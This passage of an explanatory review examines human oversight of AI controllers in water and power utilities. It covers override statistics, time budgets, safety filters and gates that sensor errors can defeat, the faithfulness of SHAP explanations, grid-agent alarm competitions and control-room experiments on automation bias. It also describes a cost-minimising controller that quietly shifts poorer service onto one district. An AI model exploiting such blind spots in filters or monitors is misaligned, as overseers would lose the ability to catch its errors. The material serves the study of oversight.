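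Green also argues that these policies themselves cause harm, because they make a doubtful system look safe and put the blame on the person nearest to the failure. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

Most of this evidence comes from courts, policing and welfare, where the right answer is often disputed and the overseer may be prejudiced about the person concerned. A pump operator faces less of both problems, and usually finds out within hours whether a decision worked. Green also mentions a counterexample from Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that staff overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors. The evidence therefore doesn't show that operators are incapable of oversight. Even so, Green's proposal makes sense for utilities.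 Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and get public approval. A water utility could produce that evidence by testing its operators on faults.

### One error in five shifts

Suppose an advisory system gives an operator 40 recommendations a shift and 0.5 per cent of them are wrong, which is one error every five shifts on average. Suppose also that the operator catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the good advice. These numbers are invented but not outlandish.

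Over 100 shifts the operator sees 4,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong and 3,980 are right. The operator catches 12 of the 20 errors and rejects about 80 of the good recommendations. That makes about 92 overrides, of which 12, or 13 per cent, are justified. In general, if p is the share of advice that is wrong, c the share of errors the operator catches and f the share of good advice the operator rejects, then

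justified share of overrides = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The table keeps c at 60 per cent and f at 2 per cent and changes only the error rate.

| Advice that is wrong | Errors in 100 shifts | Errors caught | Good advice rejected | Overrides that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 120 | 76 | 61% |
| 2% | 80 | 48 | 78 | 38% |
| 1% | 40 | 24 | 79 | 23% |
| 0.5% | 20 | 12 | 80 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 2.4 | 80 | 3% |

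The operator is equally skilled in every row. As the system improves, a smaller share of overrides is correct, because there are fewer errors to find among the same amount of good advice. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, catching every error would raise that share from 13 to only 20 per cent, while halving the wrongful rejections would raise it to 23 per cent.

Overrides can be worthwhile even if only a small share of them catch errors. The operator in the example rejects about 6.6 good recommendations for each error caught. That is reasonable if the error would have cut off a hospital's water and each rejection only wasted some electricity, but not if a rejection is itself dangerous. Still, an operator who gets accurate feedback will learn that about seven in eight of their overrides were unnecessary, and may naturally start overriding less. The calculation assumes that c stays fixed as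 errors become rarer, which Parasuraman and Manzey give good reason to doubt.

The override rate can be a misleading measure of oversight, though managers and regulators may be tempted to use it. Green found several guidance documents which warn that a decision counts as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. By that standard, a perfect operator in the example would seem to be approving recommendations without checking them, because they would override only one in 200.

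A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 2 per cent of the system's advice is wrong at first, and the operator overrides it about 126 times in 100 shifts. A year later the figure is 92. The error rate may have dropped to 0.5 per cent while the operator checks as carefully as before, or the advice may be no better and the operator may now accept about 28 per cent of it without looking. Either change would produce 92 overrides, but over 100 shifts, 8 errors would get past the operator in the first case and 45 in the second.

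One way to tell these cases apart is to have an expert re-examine recommendations that the operator accepted. In 500 of them, the expert would expect to find about one error in the first case and about six in the second, so a sample of 100 would often be too small to distinguish the two. The other method is to plant errors and see who notices. Bainbridge advises against artificially raising the failure rate in live operation because operators will then stop trusting the system, so this has to be done in simulators and training sessions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training on cases known to be wrong, and adds that overriding the system should not harm the career of someone whose employer measures throughput.

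### The time budget

All this supposes that the operator has time to check. An operator must get the data, understand it, check it against an independent source and act. These steps have to fit into the time before the last moment at which action still helps:

data arrival + understanding + independent check + action ≤ deadline − time for the action to take effect

In the night-shift example, the tank runs dry 10 minutes after the trouble starts. Suppose the outflow meters report every five minutes, so the first sign of trouble may be five minutes old when it appears. If the operator then needs two minutes to understand it, four to check it and one to act, the total can be up to 12 minutes, and the tank can run dry even though the operator did nothing wrong. If the meters reported every minute, the total would be at most eight. Money spent on meters may do more for oversight here than money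 spent on explaining the model. The manual operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves at least 15 minutes just to get a feel for the plant.

If an operator must approve every action, the checks also have to fit into the shift. At seven minutes each, 40 recommendations take 4 hours and 40 minutes, which is tiring but possible in an eight-hour shift if the operator has little else to do. The operator could check at most 68 decisions in that time. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested makes 96, which would take more than eleven hours to check.

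Bainbridge argues that the right response to a failure depends on how fast it develops. Manual shutdown is workable if the plant can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response must be automatic, and if nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the plant should not be built. For failures that develop at speeds between these, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking, which takes frequent training on a realistic simulator. If the response involves more actions than a person can perform in time, the machine has to do some of them.

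Once either constraint fails, engineers and operators have to exercise control in advance by deciding which settings the controller may use, how fast it may change them, which readings will return the plant to its fallback, and who may relax any of these limits. The person on shift then watches for conditions that the limits were not designed for. This is less work than approving every action, but it is still hard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says such monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones.

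A serious objection to relying on advance limits is that nobody can write limits for failures they have not imagined. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises this objection for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps without detailed instructions. Nobody can list all their possible action sequences before deployment, and reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch their errors, so the paper calls for supervision during operation that is built more deeply into the process. The objection is weaker for a controller with 12 settings, each with a known safe range, but it still has some force because the combined effect of individually safe settings over several hours may be unsafe. It will apply in full if utilities start to use general-purpose agents to run equipment.

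### What the code and the weights leave out

When operators can't check each decision, more transparency would only partly help. An outside expert could perhaps read the system's code and its weights, the learned numbers inside a neural network. That would help with some errors, but it would not show whether the system is pursuing the right goal.

Imagine a water utility that serves a valley and a hillside. Its controller minimises the electricity bill, subject to a minimum pressure in every district:

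minimise the sum of (electricity price × energy used), with pressure in each district ≥ the legal minimum

One pumping plan costs €1,000 a night and gives both districts comfortable water pressure. Another costs €950 but leaves pressure on the hillside just above the minimum, so people on upper floors there get weak showers. The controller picks the second plan, which lowers everyone's bill slightly but worsens service only on the hillside.

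An auditor who read the weights would learn, at best, how the network predicts energy use and pressure, and those predictions may be excellent. The auditor could also read the code to find the formula above and confirm that the controller follows it. A truthful explanation of last night's decision would be that the controller chose the cheapest plan within the limits. None of this is false or hidden, but it leaves out how the burden is distributed because nobody put that in. To notice the omission, the auditor would have to bring an outside question, such as who lives on the hill. A resident who already suspects the problem could use the formula to prove it, but figures on pressure by district, before and after the controller was installed, would reveal it to people who had never thought of it.

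The operator also cannot be expected to correct for a concern that the algorithm leaves out. Green cites evidence that algorithms can instead draw people's attention away from such concerns. In simulated court cases, judges, law students and others who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything else. By analogy, an operator whose main screen shows the night's electricity cost may come to think mostly about electricity. Green recommends changing the algorithm to include the missing criterion, or no longer using it. The operator may also miss a pattern that emerges only over months, since one night of low pressure on the hill is unremarkable. Gaube and colleagues accordingly treat fairness between groups as a matter for systemic oversight.

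### What can be said for automation

Some decisions are safer without manual approval. There is too little time for approval when action is needed within seconds, and the override calculation extends the case to some slower decisions. When 0.1 per cent of advice is wrong, the operator in the example rejects 33 good recommendations for each error caught. If rejecting good advice can cause an outage, removing the approval step could reduce the total harm. However, this holds only if the error rate is known and errors are not unusually severe, and two years without a serious error do not show that a utility's next one will be small.

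Automation can also free attention for things that matter more. Bainbridge reports mixed evidence on this. In one study, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned further ahead during an emergency with the aircraft itself, but less far ahead in abnormal conditions outside it, perhaps because the autopilot was handling those. In a third, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Automation seems to help when the workload is high and the division of labour is clear. But the freed attention goes to other tasks, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when other tasks competed for attention. A utility can therefore hardly count the same hour of attention as both saved and spent on oversight.

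The most practical response is to keep people in practice. Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator time if that is impossible. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of human monitoring that reproduces the finding that returning control to people from time to time can prevent complacency. This is consistent with the finding that training fails to prevent automation bias, because giving people the task back is different from telling them to be careful. Simulators are limited because no one can simulate a fault nobody knows about. Bainbridge concludes that training should teach general strategies for working out what is wrong, since operators who learn only to follow procedures won't know what to do when no procedure fits.

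This kind of training is expensive, and she thought the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to intervene, might need the most of it. The expense will be hard to justify, particularly if the utility bought the system to save staff time.

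## What simulations show about explanations, alarms and limits

Researchers can black out a simulated grid hundreds of times without cutting off anybody's electricity, so simulation is a good way to test whether a warning comes early enough, a safety limit holds, or an explanation matches what a model does. It shows little about how people use any of these, because the studies below either leave out the human operator or simulate one with a few lines of code.

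### Agents that warn before they fail

Much of the evidence on warnings comes from "Learning to Run a Power Network", a series of competitions that the French transmission system operator RTE started in 2019. Contestants submit an agent, a program that chooses actions by itself, and the organisers run it on a simulated grid in five-minute steps. A power line that carries more than its limit for too long disconnects automatically, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. The agent can reroute power by changing how lines connect at substations, which costs almost nothing, or change what power stations produce, which is expensive. The agent fails if part of the grid loses its supply. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes how the organisers moved from a grid of 14 substations to one of 118 and added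 random line failures.

The 2021 competition was about trust. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) did not expect utilities to deploy fully autonomous agents soon. They proposed an agent that also raises an alarm when it has low confidence in its own actions, so that the operator knows when to take over and need not watch constantly. If it worked, this would partly solve Bainbridge's problem of having a person monitor a machine that hardly ever fails.

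An agent could catch every failure by raising an alarm every five minutes, so the rules ration alarms. Each one uses up 1 unit of an "attention budget", which holds at most 3 units and refills at 1.5 a day. An alarm is valid only if it comes between 60 and 10 minutes before the blackout, and ideally 35 minutes before. The organisers considered anything earlier too unspecific and anything later useless to a person who has to study the problem first. The agent must also name one of three areas of the grid. It scores 100 if there is no blackout and −200 if there is one without a valid alarm. A valid alarm earns up to 100, with deductions for poor timing and for naming the wrong area. The final score is

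0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating-cost score

The two best agents each kept the grid running through 16 of 24 simulated weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 blackouts, and the runner-up before 4 of 8. They also raised alarms before the other seven blackouts, but six came too late, only ten minutes ahead, and one came too early, 75 minutes ahead. The late alarms mostly followed the sudden loss of an important line. Marot and colleagues also found that both agents were weak at naming the right area.

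These figures leave out false alarms, which had no penalty for an agent beyond using up some of its budget. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day and kept the grid running for about 130 simulated days. That is roughly 80 alarms, of which five were useful warnings. Many of the others were not necessarily mistakes, since the agent may have warned of a real danger and then dealt with it. But an operator who responded to every alarm would usually have found the grid still running an hour later.

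Good warnings also seem harder to design for capable agents. Marot and colleagues wrote a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 simulated months with an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 with a capable agent. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these figures to 21 and 13. A capable agent solves the obvious problems that defeat a passive one, so it fails for more complicated reasons. By then, the rule may have used up the budget on alarms about problems the agent could handle.

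In the 2023 competition, the agent had to send an alert when it might not cope if a line failed within the next hour. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) gives the scores of the top three contestants, one of which was Artelys, a consultancy. They scored similarly for running the grid, at 61.5, 61.9 and 59.4, but their alert scores were 61.1, 49.0 and 46.6. Agents that run a grid about equally well can evidently differ in how well they foresee their own failures, and a buyer who compared only the scores for running the grid would miss this. Artelys reports that it came first, although van der Sar and colleagues put another team ahead of it in the 2023 competition.

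Artelys also tested its agent on a more realistic simulator that the agent had not trained on. The score fell from 66.2 to 61.7, then rose to 63.3 after some retraining. The drop was modest, but the score excluded the alerts, so it doesn't show whether they still worked on the new simulator. An agent that performs slightly worse on a real grid and doesn't detect the decline would be more dangerous than the drop in score suggests.

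The attention budget is an assumption about operators that nobody tested on real people. A real operator's patience probably doesn't recover at a rate of 1.5 alarms a day, and a person may ignore the fourth alarm after three pointless ones. The scoring also assumes that 35 minutes' notice is useful. In one simulated week, the runner-up made a long series of switching actions before it failed, and Marot and colleagues thought it had lost direction. An operator who took over at that point would have had to work with a grid connected in an unfamiliar way. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, an earlier paper from RTE (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), warned that persuasive recommendations could gradually erode operators' expertise. The simulation can't test for this because its simulated operator has no expertise.

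### A filter between the AI and the equipment

An alarm of this kind works only if the agent can detect that it is in trouble. A filter does not depend on that, because conventional software between the AI and the equipment checks each proposed action against fixed limits and blocks any that would break them. The building management system in the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues did something similar.

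Many grid agents have a related device, a gate, which determines when the agent may act. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning agent of 2022, which stays inactive as long as the highest line load looks safe. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a similar gate. The gate limits needless switching and also leaves fewer decisions to check.

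Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power line has a limit of 200 megawatts (MW) and its meter reads 150 MW. The filter adds the expected effect of each proposed action to the reading and blocks any action that would bring the total above 180 MW, which leaves a margin of 20 MW. The AI proposes to relieve an overloaded line elsewhere by moving some of that line's power onto this one.

| Proposed action and conditions | Flow the filter calculates | Real flow and real limit | Result |
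|---|---|---|---|
| Add 40 MW, all data correct | 190 | 190 of 200 | Blocked, as intended |
| Add 20 MW, all data correct | 170 | 170 of 200 | Allowed, and safe |
| Add 20 MW on a hot, still day | 170 | 170 of 165 | Allowed, but overloaded |
| Add 20 MW, meter reads 35 too low | 170 | 205 of 200 | Allowed, but overloaded |
| Add 40 MW, meter reads 20 too high | 190 | 170 of 200 | Blocked, though safe |

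In the third row the stated limit is out of date, because a line sheds less heat in hot, still air and can safely carry less. In the fourth, the limit is right and the meter is wrong. The filter works exactly as designed in both. It lets an overload through whenever

meter error + limit error > stated limit − calculated flow

The right-hand side is 30 here, and each of the two errors is 35. Errors of 20 and 15 would together have the same effect, though neither would matter alone. A wider margin that blocked everything above 160 would stop both overloads, but it would also block the safe action in the second row and leave the other line overloaded.

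The last row is easy to overlook because a blocked action looks like caution. A filter checks only what the AI proposes, and usually allows it to do nothing. In the night-shift example, the controller leaves the pumps off because the tank looks full. That command is within every limit, and a filter that uses the same stuck sensor would not block it. A gate has the same weakness. If the meter on an overloaded line reads too low, the agent may never start.

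Giving the filter independent data therefore helps more than adding rules that use the same meter. On a grid, the power entering a substation has to equal the power leaving it, so a meter that is off by 35 MW makes the two totals disagree. A water utility can do the same check with its tanks and flow meters. An operator can follow these checks without understanding the AI.

### Explaining the model or simulating the action

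Most proposals for making a learned controller transparent involve explaining its decisions. A common method is a feature ranking, which lists the inputs that contributed most to an output. SHAP, the best-known technique, uses a formula from game theory to divide an output into one contribution from each input.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses SHAP to explain an industrial compressed-air controller at three levels. Averages over many decisions show which inputs generally matter, such as the pressure or the demand forecast. Plots of each input against its contribution help engineers judge whether the controller has learned something physically plausible. A breakdown of a single decision shows which inputs pushed the output up or down. The first two are mainly useful to engineers before a controller goes into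 service, while an operator on shift would use the third.

A ranking that attributed nearly the whole decision to one level sensor could help the operator of the emptying tank a little by identifying the sensor to check. But it wouldn't show that the sensor was wrong, and an operator in a hurry might take the ranking as confirmation that the tank was full.

Even that limited help requires the ranking to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what drives the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits this into two conditions. The contributions must predict what happens when the inputs change, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. For example, SHAP might attribute 6 points of pump speed to the tank level and 1 point to the electricity price. A tester could set the level reading to its usual value, rerun the pump controller and check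 whether the speed changes by about 6 points, then repeat the comparison many times with different inputs. The second condition rules out combinations that could never occur, such as an empty tank with water pouring out of it, because the controller's response to those reveals little about its normal behaviour.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's scores with the real effects of 116 features inside a language model. The scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effects, at 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. They had no significant correlation with the direction of the effects, meaning whether a feature pushed the output up or down. A simpler method did better on direction in one of the set-ups, at 0.41.

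This is worrying, but the evidence comes from language models. SHAP may well do better on a cooling controller with 50 named sensor readings, which is much easier to explain because anyone with a simulator can change a reading and rerun it. A utility should therefore run the test on its own controller before it shows operators the charts. It should also test explanations written in ordinary prose, which can read equally well whether or not they match the calculation behind them. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, for example, describes GridMind, an assistant that uses language models to interpret grid analyses for operators in plain language.

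An alternative to explaining the model is to simulate what its proposed action would do. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues did this in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), turning the 2022 winner into an advisory system. When a line is about to overload, the agent searches for remedies and presents a ranked list within three seconds. The operator can test each option in a load-flow simulation, which calculates the power on every line after the change. No option takes effect until the operator confirms it.

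For an operator with ten minutes to decide, a simulated result such as "Line 12 will fall from 104 to 91 per cent of its limit" is usually more useful than a feature ranking, because the operator can compare it with experience and, afterwards, with the meter. Nobody has to understand the neural network to use this prediction, since it comes from a load-flow calculation, a method grid companies used long before they had AI.

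Dorfer and colleagues note that the agent's own simulator relies on forecasts of demand and weather, so its accuracy varies. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested the effect of wrong forecasts by making switching plans for one set of conditions and applying them in four others, with wind output 10 per cent higher or lower everywhere, or 25 per cent higher in one half of the grid and 25 per cent lower in the other. More than 75 per cent of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share did much worse, with overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. They developed the agent themselves and describe the four cases as arbitrary, so the 75 per cent figure is a rough indication at best.

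Another problem is that the agent chose its proposal by simulating the options. If the operator's screen runs the same simulation with the same forecast, the result will nearly always support the proposal, and the operator will have confirmed the AI's assumptions without testing them. This problem is worse for the cooling controller, because its predictions come from its own neural networks. A useful check would simulate the proposal again with less wind, a failed line or a different level reading, and show the operator the worst result. This would pick out the small share of fragile actions, which a feature ranking or a single simulation would probably miss. Fuxjäger and colleagues were considering something similar for their assistant.

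Explanations are still better for other purposes. A simulated outcome won't show that a controller has learned to rely on a sensor the utility plans to remove, and an engineer repairing a model needs to know which inputs caused its errors. Finding out how operators respond to either kind of information requires experiments with people.

### When many companies use AI

All of these tests involve one AI system that controls the whole simulated grid, whereas real grids have many companies making their own decisions. A 2025 working paper from the American research organisation RAND models what happens as more of these companies acquire AI (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*).

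The model is a game between generating companies, which decide how much power to produce, and aggregators, which decide how much to take on behalf of consumers. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, but all of them suffer a large penalty if supply and demand don't match. In each round, one randomly chosen company may change its decision. It usually picks an option with a high payoff, but occasionally picks a bad one. The sum of the payoffs measures how well the whole grid performs.

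Tapia and colleagues gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve companies of each type, and ran each case 50 times, with 1,000 rounds per run. They tested four advantages for AI users separately, and three caused no trouble: acting more often, losing communications less often, and picking the best option more reliably. Trouble arose only when AI users could consider every possible option while the other companies considered only small changes.

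With few AI users, the grid's score rose to about −15,000, close to the best possible value of about 0. With more AI users, the grid improved faster at first, but more runs then fell to a stable state at about −4.5 million. The paper is inconsistent about whether three or six AI users of each type was still safe. When the researchers also restricted AI users to small changes, the decline stopped and the score settled at about −970,000, far better than −4.5 million but clearly worse than with a few unrestricted users.

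The working paper proposes that companies without AI act as a buffer, which shrinks as AI spreads. For example, if companies without AI can change their output by at most 5 MW at a time, a bad choice by one of them does little harm, and the next company can correct it. If companies with AI can change theirs by 100 MW, undoing a bad choice may take twenty of these smaller steps, and another AI user may make a second bad choice in the meantime. RAND's summary for a general audience instead describes companies without AI as struggling to make sense of the others' moves. The model doesn't represent companies making sense of anything, so the working paper's account is more reliable.

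Several limitations make this result unreliable as a forecast. The paper has had no formal peer review, its results come from a single algorithm, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. The simulation doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures. In the decisive runs, "AI" means only that a company has more options to choose from. Because the main runs changed one advantage at a time, they don't show what happens when companies with more options are also better at choosing among them. Companies would presumably pay for that combination, and it might remove much of the effect.

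The mechanism is still plausible enough to matter for oversight. In the model, a company can cause harm by choosing an option it was allowed to choose, without a faulty sensor or a broken limit. A careful operator in its control room might see nothing to override, and a filter set for the company's own equipment would let the action through. The damage depends on how many other companies have the same freedom, which operators cannot see from a single control room. The AI Act's duties apply to each provider and each utility for its own system, so they would not reveal this either.

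A transmission system operator or a regulator can see more of the system, and could limit how far any company may move in one step. Judging by the score of −970,000, limiting every company would probably work badly. Leaving a few companies unrestricted works better in the model, but then somebody has to know how many companies already use such tools. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system.

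## What experiments with control-room staff have found

To test oversight, researchers need people who do the job, an AI that is sometimes wrong, and a record of whether the people noticed its errors. No published experiment in an infrastructure control room seems to have had all three. Studies with grid operators and engineers have mostly measured speed, workload, trust and ease of use. The studies that counted how often people accepted bad advice recruited airline pilots or members of the public.

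### Grid engineers and an early recommender

In contingency analysis, grid operators regularly work out what would happen if any single line, transformer or generator failed. If a failure would overload something, they change the grid beforehand. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tested a neural network called ACAT, which recommends such changes to the operator.

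*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of ACAT with one participant, an engineer with a doctorate who had worked for several utilities. Over three part-days in a simulated control room, he solved problems of about ten minutes each, alternately with and without ACAT. He worked on every problem both ways, on different days. He was slightly faster without the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. His heart rate suggested that he worked a little harder with ACAT early in a trial. He often ignored its advice and relied on the operations manual and his own experience.

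He had good reasons to reject advice from ACAT. It identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, and its advice departed from normal operating practice. But nobody can say whether he rejected the right parts, because the researchers had not planted any errors or sorted the advice into good and bad. The case therefore can't establish that oversight succeeded, even though an experienced person rejected doubtful advice. ACAT was also an early prototype, and the result is now mostly of historical interest.

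Sorting the advice would have been difficult. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), points out that a contingency usually has several acceptable solutions, so the laboratory scores results with penalties. The system penalty adds up how far parts of the grid are outside their limits. The action penalty adds up how much the operator changed, for example by switching lines or turning power stations up or down.

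In *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) used refined versions of these penalties in experiments with operations engineering staff on a standard test grid. The participants reduced the system penalty in 85 per cent of scenarios. On the penalty for gradual adjustments, such as changes in generation, a participant with ACAT scored as well as or better than the participant without it in 57 per cent of scenarios, and better than ACAT alone in 83 per cent.

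The 57 per cent is weak evidence that ACAT helped, because it includes ties. Even if the tool made no difference, participants would do better with ACAT by chance in about half of the scenarios where the scores differed. They did better without it in the 43 per cent of scenarios not counted as successes.

The 83 per cent is more interesting because it suggests that the engineers improved on the AI. But they could have reached that figure either by correcting ACAT's advice or by ignoring it and solving the problem themselves, as the engineer in the earlier test often did. Neither would show that they could tell its good advice from its bad, which is the ability that matters once a tool is good enough for people to follow it most of the time.

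### Students in a simulated chemical plant

A much larger experiment used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. For *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, and split them into four groups of 23. The first group, the baseline, had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarm prioritisation, which filters out less important alarms. The third had alarm prioritisation and on-screen procedures. The fourth had both of these and an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps to take. The analysis covers 87 of the participants.

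Each participant dealt with three faults. In one, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed. In another, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, a reactor overheated amid a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor under control until the 18th minute, when a colleague in the field was supposed to have repaired the cooling.

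In both tank faults, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than the group with the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI. It also had fewer alarms to deal with. This could help when time is short, as it was for the operator of the emptying water tank. But in the alarm flood, when an operator most needs help, the AI made almost no measurable difference, except that people acknowledged more alarms.

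The AI also did not significantly change the error rate in any of the three faults. An error meant a bad final result, such as a tank whose pressure had not recovered or a reactor that had set off its highest temperature alarm. The only aid that came with significantly fewer errors was alarm prioritisation, during the flood. People who had it also kept the reactor stable for longer. The error result is uncertain because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would normally look significant by chance. Even so, a utility that can afford only one improvement may want to choose alarm prioritisation over an AI adviser.

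*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator and faults to compare people with and without AI, with 47 participants in total. In this study, the AI also suggested an exact value for a control, such as a valve setting, which the participant then entered by hand. The two papers come from the same research project and probably share participants, so they don't independently confirm each other.

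Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested value as optimal and measured any departure from it as the participant's error. This is defensible in a controlled simulation, and it showed how closely people followed the advice. But it equates agreement with the AI with good performance, so a participant who checked the number carefully would have received the same score as one who copied it without thinking.

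According to the questionnaires, the group with AI had a lower workload but also lower situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next). According to the abstract, awareness increased, which contradicts the results in the body of the paper. Eye-tracking data partly support the lower figure, because people with AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures. The plant's final condition was about the same in both groups. The AI group had a lower overall performance score, but this is hard to interpret because the score is based on recovery time, and the AI group recovered faster. The researchers may have reversed a scale.

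Some participants followed only the AI's suggestions, some kept to the procedures, and others compared the two. An average across everyone who had the AI therefore combines people who oversaw it carefully with people who hardly oversaw it at all. Participants who thought it important to validate the AI also opened more plant displays.

Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier nuclear-plant experiment with 32 graduate students in which a support system cut both errors and decision time by 25 per cent. Experienced operators may not benefit as much, because they already know many of the steps. They might also be better at spotting bad advice, but neither formaldehyde paper tested anyone's ability to do so.

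### TenneT's eight operators

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) evaluated GridOptions, the advisory system that the Dutch transmission system operator TenneT uses to prevent overloaded lines, with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator filled in a questionnaire on trust and then worked through 11 small tasks with the tool in the control room. Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

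Three of the eight returned for another session, where they did a few broader tasks and rated the tool. The researchers had chosen two of them for doing especially well the first time and the third for doing less well. On scales from 0 to 100, the eight operators scored 90 for completing the small tasks and 69.2 for trust. The three who returned rated usability at 91.7 and workload at zero.

The workload of zero reflects the test more than the job, because the operators were trying out a tool on a few tasks. Viebahn and colleagues accept that a more stressful situation could produce different results. The study also did not compare these operators with others who worked without the tool. It is good evidence that these operators can use GridOptions despite their moderate trust in AI.

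The test does not show whether operators would catch a mistake by the AI. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the AI never offered a poor solution, and they suggest including poor solutions in future tests. Such a test could start with the final step, in which operators open a substation drawing to see the exact switching actions. The researchers observed that operators sometimes skipped this step because they already knew the actions. This is a sensible shortcut for an expert, but it could let a wrong switching action through.

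### Experiments in which the AI was wrong

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, gave people bad advice while they tried to land a probe on Mars. The 180 participants, 90 in each of two phases, were adults in the United States recruited through a website, not operators. After training, each person decided ten times whether to go ahead with a landing or abort it.

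Participants judged a probe's proposed landing, saw the AI's verdict, and then made a final decision. The AI was always right in one phase and right 60 per cent of the time in the other, where it failed under a particular condition that nobody had told the participants about. The researchers also varied what people knew before their first judgement. Some saw only charts of the probe's path. Others first saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle, and some of this second group also had to answer simple questions about those details so that they would take them in.

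People who received the background information made better judgments, both before and after they saw the AI's verdict. They were also better at working out when the AI would fail. The 2024 journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, also reports that the method reduced over-reliance. Participants knew enough about the situation to disagree with the AI without being told how it worked.

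Errors were much easier to catch in this experiment than they would be in a control room. The AI was wrong in four decisions out of ten, its errors followed a pattern, and there was no time limit. The background information was also correct throughout, unlike the tank level in the night-shift example. The results support giving operators independent information and asking for their judgment before they see the AI's. They can't show how well this works when errors are rare or when the information is wrong.

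*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) is closer to real work because its participants were airline pilots who had to choose an airport for a diverted flight. In one scenario, Hanover was a poor choice because of heavy traffic, which the system did not take into account. The researchers counted it as over-reliance if a pilot chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

With one version of the AI, pilots were four times as likely to do this as pilots without AI. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that started at 0.56, so the AI may have made no difference or even helped. Three of the pilots who received recommendations ignored them, and two of those three were the only ones in the group who had thought of the traffic. These numbers are very small, but this is a realistic example of an error that professionals can catch only if they think about something the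 system leaves out.

### Whether experts are less prone to automation bias

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments on AI that helps people analyse data, in fields such as medicine and education. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. The count is a little unreliable, since the list of nine includes one study twice and the breakdown of who took part adds up to ten. The pattern is more informative than the total:

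- Five studies that found the bias used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.
- Two more used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them tasks that were not part of their work.
- Three had experts do realistic tasks and found much weaker bias.
- The four studies that found no bias also had experts do realistic tasks.

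Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from people who have no incentive to check the AI properly, such as online workers who earn more by finishing quickly. If they are right, the bias may be weaker among control-room operators, who have strong reasons to care whether the water supply keeps running.

However, Parasuraman and Manzey's older review found that experts are not immune. The two reviews may describe different situations. People in the older experiments had to do several tasks at once, while an expert in a short experiment often has one case to study and knows that researchers will look at the answer. Even a realistic task doesn't reproduce ordinary working life, where staff may have no reason to doubt a tool for years.

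Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely on AI more if they see its recommendation before forming their own opinion. This agrees with the Mars experiment and is probably the most useful design lesson in this literature, but having people form an opinion first makes each check take longer.

The table compares the control-room studies with the two that tested bad advice on other people.

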